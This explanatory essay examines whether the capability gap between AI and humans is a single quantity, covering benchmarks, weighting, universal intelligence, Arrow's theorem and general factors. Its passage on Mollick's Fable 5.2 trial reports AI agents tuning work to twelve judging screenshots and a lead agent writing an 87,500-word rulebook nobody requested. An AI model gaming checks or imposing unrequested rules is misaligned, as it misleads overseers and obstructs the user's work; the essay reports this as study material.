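# Whether the capability gap between AI and humans is one quantity or many

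## What it means to say that AI is ahead of or behind humans

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as behind humans, level with them or ahead of them, which treats the gap as a single distance that narrows as AI improves. Results on particular problems fit this description less well. Chess programs, for example, have beaten the best human players since the 1990s but can do nothing else. In a paper on the ethics of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reported near-universal agreement among AI professionals that AI falls short of humans "in some critical sense", even though algorithms had already beaten humans in many specific domains. People still dispute whether that critical sense refers to one quantity or is only shorthand for many separate results.

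### Basic terms

A *task* is a piece of work with stated conditions and a standard of success. One example is solving the fifteen problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, in three hours without a calculator. A *capability* is what an agent can do under suitable conditions, not just what it does on one occasion. A student who sits the exam with a fever may solve four problems and still be capable of solving ten. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different systems face the same test. The 2025 AIME problems serve as a benchmark for mathematics. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark for visual reasoning, made up of puzzles in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another.

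A *human baseline* is the human result that researchers compare with an AI's. The Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used a human mean of 6.24 problems for AIME 2025 and 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1. Neither figure represents humanity as a whole. The forum essay *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* criticises treating "human performance" as one well-defined value, since results on the same task vary widely with a person's intelligence, knowledge and experience.

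A *task gap* is the difference between an AI system's results and those of a stated group of humans on one task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on AIME 2025 and 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Problems solved and percentages are different units, so Morris and colleagues divided each difference by the spread of the human scores:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ the human mean and σ the human standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the mean. For mathematics this gives (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, about two standard deviations above the human mean. For the puzzles it gives (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02, about one standard deviation below it.

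A *general gap* is a single difference meant to summarise how far apart AI and humans are across all tasks. The mean of the two figures above is 0.49, which would put Gemini 2.5 Pro about half a standard deviation ahead of humans, but this describes neither result. A *capability profile* lists a separate level for each of several abilities, so such figures are not combined.

*Jaggedness* is unevenness in an AI system's results across tasks, judged against what people would expect from a human. Humans are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of humans. Gemini 2.5 Pro is jagged in this sense because it scores well above the human mean in contest mathematics and below it on visual puzzles. These two benchmarks only illustrate the method, and the human mean for mathematics comes from a much more expert group than the one for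 puzzles.

### One line from mouse to machine

The best-known picture of a general gap puts every mind on one line. *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay by Yudkowsky, contrasts two versions of that line. The first, suggested by everyday life, runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second, Yudkowsky's own, has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein crowded together near the left, and continues right to minds far beyond any human. Yudkowsky placed the two humans so close because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is much further away in the space of possible designs. He recalled that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein belonged way off on the right.

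In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described AI as moving along a line of intelligence. It starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of work, then that of a chimpanzee, then that of the village idiot, and "a few moments later" it has passed the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom argued that relatively minor changes to the brain must explain the whole distance from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. Only about 250,000 generations separate Witten from the ancestor he shares with Kanzi, an ape who mastered 200 symbols, and complicated mechanisms take longer than that to evolve. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the same comparison. Brundage (2015) noted in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky there.

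The picture contains two claims that need separate support. The first is that there is a line on which any mind has a place, and the second is that all humans occupy a short stretch of it. Yudkowsky's anatomical argument bears only on the second claim, and the distance it measures is between brain designs. A language model has no hippocampus or cerebellum, so the argument doesn't give it a position on the line.

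Bostrom's talk also uses a different measure. He and his colleagues had asked AI experts by what year they saw an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. They defined "human-level" as the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. Someone could check that definition one occupation at a time, without placing AI and humans on a single scale. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thought "intelligence" was nothing more unified than this, "just the name we give to being better at many mental tasks". He concluded that if many separate mental modules do the work, there is no one place to improve, and no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

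### The objection from uneven systems

The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* argues that humans and AI do not fit on the same scale, at least if the scale has only one dimension. Its example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write Python and dozens of human languages but, when asked in 2025 for a text of exactly 269 words, produced 401. The post argues that no human is like this, and that no upbringing could produce one, even if a child's whole environment were designed for the purpose. One position on a line cannot describe a system that is roughly as good as experts at one thing and useless at another, closely related thing.

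Several readers disagreed. One found the word count an unfair test because a language model produces tokens, which are chunks of text that need not coincide with words. The comparable exercise for a person would be to talk until they had used 269 words that begin with T. Another reader gave the 269-word task to o3, an OpenAI model, which completed it. The author had meanwhile withdrawn one of the other examples because Gemini had finished the video game Pokémon. A further reply argued that the line may never have worked for animals either, since a chimpanzee probably picks a safe path through the treetops better than an athletic human would.

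The strongest defense of the line came from a reader who granted that AI capabilities were spiky but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. On that timescale, a single variable would describe events well enough. The author did not deny that AI might surpass humans broadly, but still thought the line was a poor description of how it would get there.

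Examples of silly mistakes date quickly, but the objection depends only on some mixture of strength and failure persisting. The reply about the trend has force when that mixture disappears, because a system that beats people on nearly everything is ahead of them however one weighs the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro is a small example. Morris and colleagues put it 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human means on the two benchmarks that had split its predecessor, so it is now ahead on both, but by different amounts.

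### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Stronger AI systems have not settled what it means to be ahead of or behind humans. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) credited AI with gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and in the same passage called its performance "jagged". In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that its new model, Astra, might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many rival definitions. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the debate tends to conflate how intelligent a system is with how general it is. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, and the first large language models could attempt many kinds of task but were barely articulate.

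Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and tested whether it was AGI by giving it work to do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, posted on 9 November 2026, the day the model was released, Mollick (2026) took AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI by this definition. He acknowledged that the definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

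Some of the projects went well from a single instruction. Mollick asked for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and got a short film made entirely with code, which he judged to be at the level of a human expert working under the same restriction. He also asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, something for which, as far as he could tell, no public instructions exist. Fable studied the keyboard's two control programs to learn how to colour the keys and take input from the knob and joystick, then wrote six games that ran on the first try. Finally, he asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments are planning, with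 a first edition drawn from the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

The lapses came in longer projects where quality is partly a matter of taste. Mollick asked Fable for a fun version of a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable researched and built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it, sometimes using other AI systems. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course site with tests. The next included a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, Fable wrote confident readings and ignored what Auden had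 said about the poems. Each repair took minutes once Mollick pointed out the problem, but he wrote that Fable "did not notice any of these problems itself".

In *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the same weakness on a larger scale in two other projects. One was a research paper on entrepreneurship. On first reading, Mollick thought it better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but Fable had answered every criticism with further analysis and deleted nothing, and the paper reached 182 pages. The other was a collection of 3D worlds, which Fable produced by directing teams of AI agents. They built 328 worlds of uneven quality in two days, and three teams independently made a cyclone of circling animals. Mollick told Fable to stop building and polish what it had. The agents responded by setting up a test in which a new version had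 to beat the old one on twelve screenshots before a panel of AI judges. Teams began tuning their worlds to the twelve screenshots. The lead agent banned this and tightened the rules, and by the next morning there was a handbook of 84 sections that Mollick had never requested. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and getting one world approved took about a day. Nearly every project had critics, checkers or judges that found and patched faults, but they did not check whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun.

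These are one person's judgments rather than measured task gaps, because no group of humans did the same tasks under the same conditions. Mollick compared the business plan and the paper with student work, which he knows well, but he has no comparable professional standing in film or on Auden. The model's cost also limits checking. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but said he could not afford to test the model himself. Mollick was unsure whether the lapses showed a difference in taste, a vague instruction or a weakness of the model, and he traced the handbook back to his own use of the word "polish".

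The trial does show that the unevenness has shifted. In April 2025, Mollick (quoted in Willison, 2025) called the models of the time jagged because they were superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others, so people needed expertise to tell which was which. By November 2026 he thought the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors, which made it harder to describe. Comparisons between AI systems run into a similar difficulty. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but was the one to use for very hard, complex or long tasks.

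### Three positions

One interpretation of such results is that there is a single general gap between AI and humans. On this view, tasks differ in difficulty and every system has quirks, but the scores reflect an overall level of capability, which "almost AGI" roughly describes. People who hold this view expect a system that improves at mathematics and programming to improve at most other things too, and they treat the remaining failures as noise or as abilities that will come later.

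On another view, there is only a capability profile, in which AI can be above or below the human level in each of several abilities, such as memory, reasoning or judgment. Fable would rank high in programming and research and lower in knowing when work is good enough. A single overall figure omits these differences, and two people who weigh the abilities differently can disagree about whether AI is ahead, even if they agree on the profile.

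The most sceptical position is that there are only task gaps. Words such as "reasoning" and "judgment" group tasks by what they demand of humans, and an AI system that does well on one task in a group may do badly on another. On this view, Fable's accurate and tedious website would be evidence only about that task, under those instructions, and about very similar tasks.

The disagreement affects how people assess AI on a new task. Someone who believes in the general gap will predict the result from the system's overall level. Someone who believes in profiles will first ask which abilities the task requires, and someone who accepts only task gaps will want to test the system on the task.

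A person's success at one task usually helps predict their success at others, largely because people share *common sense*, the everyday knowledge and judgment they expect one another to have without being told. An employer who hires an accountant on the strength of an exam also relies on abilities the exam never covered, such as noticing when a report has grown too long for anyone to read. The employer can do this because both of them have similar bodies and needs, grew up among other people, and have spent years taking part in the same language and customs. An AI system may pass the exam without that background, so its success is weaker evidence of its other abilities. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists go further and hold that common sense depends on *embodiment*, having a body that senses, moves and has needs, and learning through it. Mollick's handbook only partly fits the worry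 that AI lacks common sense. A person told to polish some 3D worlds would probably not write a rulebook the length of a novel, but Mollick has seen the same habit in many good organisations, and he remarked that many humans would also fail to qualify as generally intelligent if creating a bureaucracy ruled it out.

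## What a single general gap would require: an ordering, a unit and a weighting of tasks

To say that AI is a certain distance behind humans in general, we need a rule for deciding who is ahead when each side wins on some tasks, and that rule has to fix how much each task counts. If the distance is to have a size, we also need a unit that means the same for weak results as for strong ones. Decathlon officials use a points table, which they have rewritten several times, to turn seconds and metres from running, jumping and throwing events into one total, but there is no agreed table for comparing AI and humans.

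### Dominance

The least controversial way to rank two agents is *dominance*. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A student with marks of 80, 70 and 60 dominates a student with 75, 70 and 40, and nobody has to decide which subject matters most. The ranking also stays the same if an examiner replaces the marks with other numbers, as long as better work still gets a higher number.

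Dominance, which requires scoring at least as well on every task, leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose a human scores 80, 70 and 60 percent on three tasks and an AI system scores 95, 65 and 30. The AI scores higher on the first task and the human scores higher on the other two, so neither dominates. Mathematicians call dominance a *partial order* because it ranks only some pairs. Height is a *total order* because, of any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall.

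Dominance, where one agent beats the other on every task, becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If two agents were equally likely to win each task and the results were independent, one of them would win all of three tasks a quarter of the time, but all of ten tasks only once in 512 comparisons. Real results are not independent, since a system that does well on one test tends to do well on others, a pattern that researchers summarise with a general factor. Still, each new task is another chance for an agent that has lost all the others to win one.

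### Weights

Ranking agents that are each better at different tasks requires deciding how much each task counts. The usual method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results, with weights that sum to 1. The three-task example shows how much the ranking depends on these weights.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 76 |
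| AI | 95 | 65 | 30 | 63.3 | 82.5 |

With equal weights the human leads by 6.7 points. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 the AI leads by 6.5, although no score has changed. The AI is 15 points ahead on the first task, 5 behind on the second and 30 behind on the third, so it leads overall whenever

15w₁ > 5w₂ + 30w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three weights. Exactly a quarter of all possible combinations of weights satisfy this. The example is not a freak, either. Whenever neither of two agents dominates, each of them comes out ahead under some weights, because one can always put nearly all the weight on a task that it wins.

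Weighting all tasks equally is still a choice, because the result depends on how someone has divided up the work. If the makers of the test split the first task into three similar ones, with the same scores on each, the averages over the five tasks become 74 for the human and 76 for the AI. A benchmark with many mathematics problems and few about planning a day weights mathematics heavily, whether or not its makers meant it to. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, noted that benchmarks generally rank systems by their mean score over tasks, and called this an "unspoken" utilitarian principle. The mean adds up task scores as a utilitarian adds up people's welfare, so a large gain on one task can make up for losses on the rest.

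If the weights are fixed, developers can also train for the tasks that most easily raise the overall score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats including benchmark data in a model's training as a manipulation of the ranking, with a separate cost for each dataset. In the example, a developer who found the third task easy to improve could train the AI on that task alone, raise its score from 30 to 51, and put the AI ahead "in general" under equal weights.

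### Units

Adding percentages assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. But a system that goes from 50 to 55 percent removes a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 90 to 95 percent removes half. The second improvement is bigger for someone who has to check and repair the errors.

*Log-odds* are a common alternative. If p is the share of correct answers, the odds are p / (1 − p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

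log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50 percent becomes 0, and scores of 90 and 95 percent become 2.20 and 2.94. On this scale the step from 90 to 95 is almost four times as large as the step from 50 to 55. The human's three scores become 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, with a mean of 0.88. The AI's become 2.94, 0.62 and −0.85, with a mean of 0.91. With equal weights, the AI now leads, whereas it trailed by 6.7 percentage points on the original scale.

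The choice between percentages and log-odds depends on what the scale is for. Percentages suit an employer who earns the same amount for every correct answer, while log-odds better suit an engineer who finds the last few errors the hardest to remove. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that taking a mean presupposes that differences on the scale are meaningful, which is not the case for a criterion such as interpretability. The standard deviations of the previous section make different tests comparable, but they measure distance by the spread of a particular group of people, so a more varied group makes the same AI look closer to the human mean. Another proposed unit is task length, the time a person needs for the longest tasks that a system can finish.

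### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply the order, the weights and the unit all at once. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in E

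- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. (The letter has nothing to do with the human mean of the previous section.) One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
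- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every additional bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
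- Σ means that one adds up the results, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

If this formula is right, a general gap exists and equals the AI's Υ minus the human's. Every agent has a score, from one that acts at random up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter could not give the environments equal weights, since there are infinitely many of them. They justified their unequal weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but continues with 58. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that likewise favours agents who expect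 simple patterns.

Some of the resulting rankings are what one would hope for. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It ranks below a very simple program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. Humans are harder to place. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wondered whether they would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain processes input from the human senses.

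No one can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter regarded this as a problem for testing rather than for the definition, and suggested approximating the score by sampling environments at random. Other critics object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine an agent's score almost completely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also don't reflect how much people care about a task, so a trivial guessing game counts for far more than diagnosing a disease because its rules fit into a shorter program.

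### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a statistics language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore had to fix a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs the programs whose lengths they count. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator added, so switching machines changes the complexity of any object by no more than the translator's length. That change hardly matters for many purposes, but it can make a large difference to the weights. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and a different machine may add bits to some environments and remove them from others.

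Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, which has the top score on its own machine, scores close to zero on another.

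One of Leike and Hutter's constructions uses an environment in which an agent that starts with AIXI's first action never gets any reward, and an agent that starts with any other action gets the full reward forever. The weights give this environment 99.9 percent of the total and leave 0.1 percent for all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. These weights are allowed because the only requirement is that every environment has a weight above zero. They concluded that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

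The proof relies on strange machines, and a defender of universal intelligence can say that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agreed that such machines should be considered unnatural, but there is no accepted test for a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a unique set of weights by looking for the machines that are easiest for other machines to simulate, and showed that this method does not produce one. One could also require short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. The proof leaves open whether the choice between sensible machines would change how a human compares with a present-day AI system, which nobody has been able to calculate. It does show that the mathematics of computation does not determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

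Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both of them to that point, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes every other choice. Another environment does the same for the second agent. Even a foolish agent therefore does better than a sensible one in some environments, so an AI could dominate humans only on a more limited set of tasks.

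### No free lunch

Since every unequal weighting seems to need a defence, one might count all possible problems equally. David Wolpert and William Macready's *no-free-lunch theorem* of 1997, in its usual form, applies this weighting to methods that search for the best value of an unknown function. Averaged equally over all possible functions on a finite set, all methods that never revisit a point perform exactly as well as each other.

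For example, suppose an agent sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to guess the fourth. If all possible sequences count equally, every guessing rule averages 50 percent, because each beginning is followed by 1 in one sequence and by 0 in another. After 1, 1, 1, the seemingly reasonable guess of another 1 is right for 1, 1, 1, 1 and wrong for 1, 1, 1, 0. A clever rule therefore does no better on average than guessing at random or always betting against the pattern.

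The theorem rules out a method that is best on every possible problem, and any ranking that counts all possible problems equally. Under that weighting, the general gap between AI and humans would be exactly zero, as would the gap between a human and a thermostat. But the theorem is compatible with an AI outdoing humans on every task that people actually have. In nearly all of the problems it averages over, the past is no guide to the future, whereas actual tasks come from a world with regularities, such as the sun rising each day and most words following the rules of grammar. An agent that exploits these regularities does better in this world and does worse only in hypothetical worlds that lack them.

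Some critics had used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem did not apply to their measure, because its weights are not uniform. They are right, but a defender of a general gap still has to say which non-uniform weighting is the right one.

### Benchmarks as elections

One might also avoid weights and units by counting wins. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats AI models as candidates and tasks as voters, with each task ranking the models from best to worst. A *cardinal* benchmark combines the numerical scores, as in the weighted averages above, and an *ordinal* benchmark combines only the rankings. Winning a task by one point counts the same as winning it by fifty in an ordinal benchmark, so it needs no common unit but cannot give the size of a gap.

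Zhang and Hardt apply to ordinal benchmarks a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950. With at least three models and two tasks, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking without contradictions, whatever the pattern of results.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks above the other overall.
- No single task decides every comparison by itself.
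- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on how any third model does.

Simple majority voting does not always produce an ordering. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They use accuracy, response time and length, as recorded by the evaluation framework HELM, as the voters instead of tasks. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another by two votes to one, so none can come first. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

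Ranking by average place avoids cycles but breaks the last condition, as the human and the AI of the worked example show. The human comes second, first and first on the three tasks, for an average place of 1.33, ahead of the AI's 1.67. Now add two weaker AI models, one scoring 85, 60 and 20 and the other 90, 50 and 10. The first AI beats both on every task. They finish last on the second and third tasks, but on the first task both beat the human, who drops to fourth. The human's average place becomes 2.00 while the AI's stays at 1.67, which puts the AI ahead. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, adding a model with lower accuracy than any of the fifteen already there dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

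Zhang and Hardt measured how common such instability is. For each benchmark they estimated its diversity, meaning how much the tasks disagree about the ranking of models, and its sensitivity to changes that shouldn't matter. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), the paper's accompanying software, gives adding weak models as an example of such a change. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. This is a problem for the idea of a general gap, because a general test has to cover tasks on which agents rank differently, and such tests have the least stable overall rankings.

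Arrow's theorem is a limited argument against a general gap. It applies only when there are at least three candidates, so it doesn't rule out comparing one AI with one human by the number of tasks each wins. (In the worked example the human wins two to one.) It also concerns rules that must work for every possible pattern of results, whereas a real benchmark produces only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the results have enough structure. One such structure is *single-peakedness*, in which all the models can be placed on a single line so that each measure has one peak, and models do worse the further they are from it in either direction. In about 41 percent of the combinations of models and measures they tried on MMLU, this held for every subject. So whether test results support a single ranking depends partly on the structure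 of the results, which one can check.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

A single general gap between AI and humans also requires human intelligence to be general, as most people assume it is. In December 2025 two well-known figures in AI disagreed about this in public. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because people cannot hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves.

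Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called a system general if its architecture would in theory let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and the large AI models of the day were approximately such systems. As for chess, he found it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

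Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with ordinary computers, and they think he seems good only because other humans are so bad. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

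Hassabis and LeCun can both be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits on time and memory, while LeCun is describing what people can do within the limits they have. But Hassabis's sense of "general" doesn't help much in measuring a gap. If brains and AI models can both learn everything in theory, all the differences that interest people come from the limits he sets aside. LeCun's "tiny sliver" argument gives all possible problems equal weight, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every method ties under that weighting. Most of those problems have no pattern to find, so a person loses little by being unable to solve them. Chess is a better example because people care about it and practise it for years, yet still lose to a program on a phone.

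Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace artificial general intelligence with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because nobody could finish testing an endless list of skills. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because finite resources go further on fewer tasks, and they conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to separate systems.

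Their criticism of human-centred definitions is useful, but the new measure requires the same choices as the old ones. Speed has a unit only once someone decides what to count. An AI that masters a card game in an hour by playing a million rounds against itself learns faster by the clock than a person who picks it up in an evening, but far slower by the number of rounds. Speeds on different tasks also need weights before they can be combined into one figure. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not defined usefulness or how to determine a task's importance, and consider the exact definition largely separate from their argument. But the definition is central to ranking two systems, because a system that learns chemistry quickly and law slowly is ahead or behind depending on what people want from it. The first half of their definition avoids the problem, because a system that can learn to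 exceed humans at every task they can do would be ahead on all of those tasks once it had adapted, whatever their weights.

### Gaps under stated conditions

A single figure for the gap can be exact if it comes with its conditions. Anyone with the scores can check the statement "On these three tasks, with equal weights and scores in percentage points, the AI is 6.7 points behind this person." The arguments above rule out giving the number without those conditions. People who disagree about the weights can still agree that the AI in the example leads for a quarter of all possible weightings in percentage points and for just under half of them in log-odds. They can then argue about which of those weightings suits the purpose at hand.

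Dominance, meaning a lead on every task, would settle who is ahead without that argument. If the AI improved to 95, 72 and 61, it would beat the human on all three tasks and would be ahead whatever the weights and scale, though the size of its lead would still depend on both. The result would also depend on how the tasks were divided, since an AI can be ahead in mathematics as a whole but behind in geometry.

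An AI that is better than humans at *almost* everything comes close to dominance, but the weights can still matter. Suppose an AI is 10 points ahead on 99 tasks and 50 points behind on the hundredth. Humans lead overall only if the hundredth task carries more than a sixth of the total weight. A weight that large would be absurd for most single tasks, but some people would give it to physical work.

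## Whether one general factor explains AI test scores

The choice of weights matters less when results on different tasks correlate. If the model that does best in mathematics usually also does best in law and programming, most weightings rank the models the same way. Psychologists have studied this pattern in human test scores for more than a century, and since 2023 researchers have looked for it in language models' scores. Most have found that one variable accounts for much of the difference between models. This variable may not measure the gap between AI and humans, because these analyses include only models.

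### Correlations, components and factors

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores on one test are an exact linear guide to those on the other, 0 when there is no such relationship, and −1 when one set falls exactly as the other rises. Here are the scores of five invented language models, in percent:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Visual puzzles |
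|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 15 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 25 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The correlation between mathematics and law is the average, across the five models, of the product of each model's two scores. Each score is expressed in standard deviations above or below the mean, this time the mean of the five models. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean in mathematics and 0.71 below it in law, so its product is 1. The five products are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 0.8. Mathematics and puzzles also correlate at 0.8, and law and puzzles at 0.7.

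The calculation does not depend on the models' average score on each test. The models average 60 percent in law and only 15 percent on the puzzles, but all three correlations would be the same if every puzzle score were 50 points higher.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that spreads the models out most. This sum is the *first principal component*. In the example, its weights are 0.59 for mathematics and 0.57 for each of the other two tests, and it captures 84 percent of the *variance*, the usual measure of how much scores differ. It would capture a third if the tests were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. A second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The weights are calculated from the data, so they depend on how the tests separate these particular models, not on how much anyone cares about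 law or puzzles.

*Factor analysis* starts from a hypothesis about how the scores arise. With a single factor, the hypothesis is

z = λg + e

Here z is a model's standardised score on a test and g is the model's position on the factor. The test's *loading*, λ, is how strongly the score depends on the factor, and e is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for mathematics and 0.84 for each of the other tests reproduce the three correlations in the example almost exactly. The factor then accounts for 77 percent of the variance, compared with 84 percent for the first principal component. The figure is lower because factor analysis excludes what is specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable. Researchers call a factor a *general factor*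 if all the tests have sizeable positive loadings on it.

### Spearman's g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, was responsible. Later researchers have confirmed the pattern across many tests and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that human ability tests have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, and that *g* accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores.

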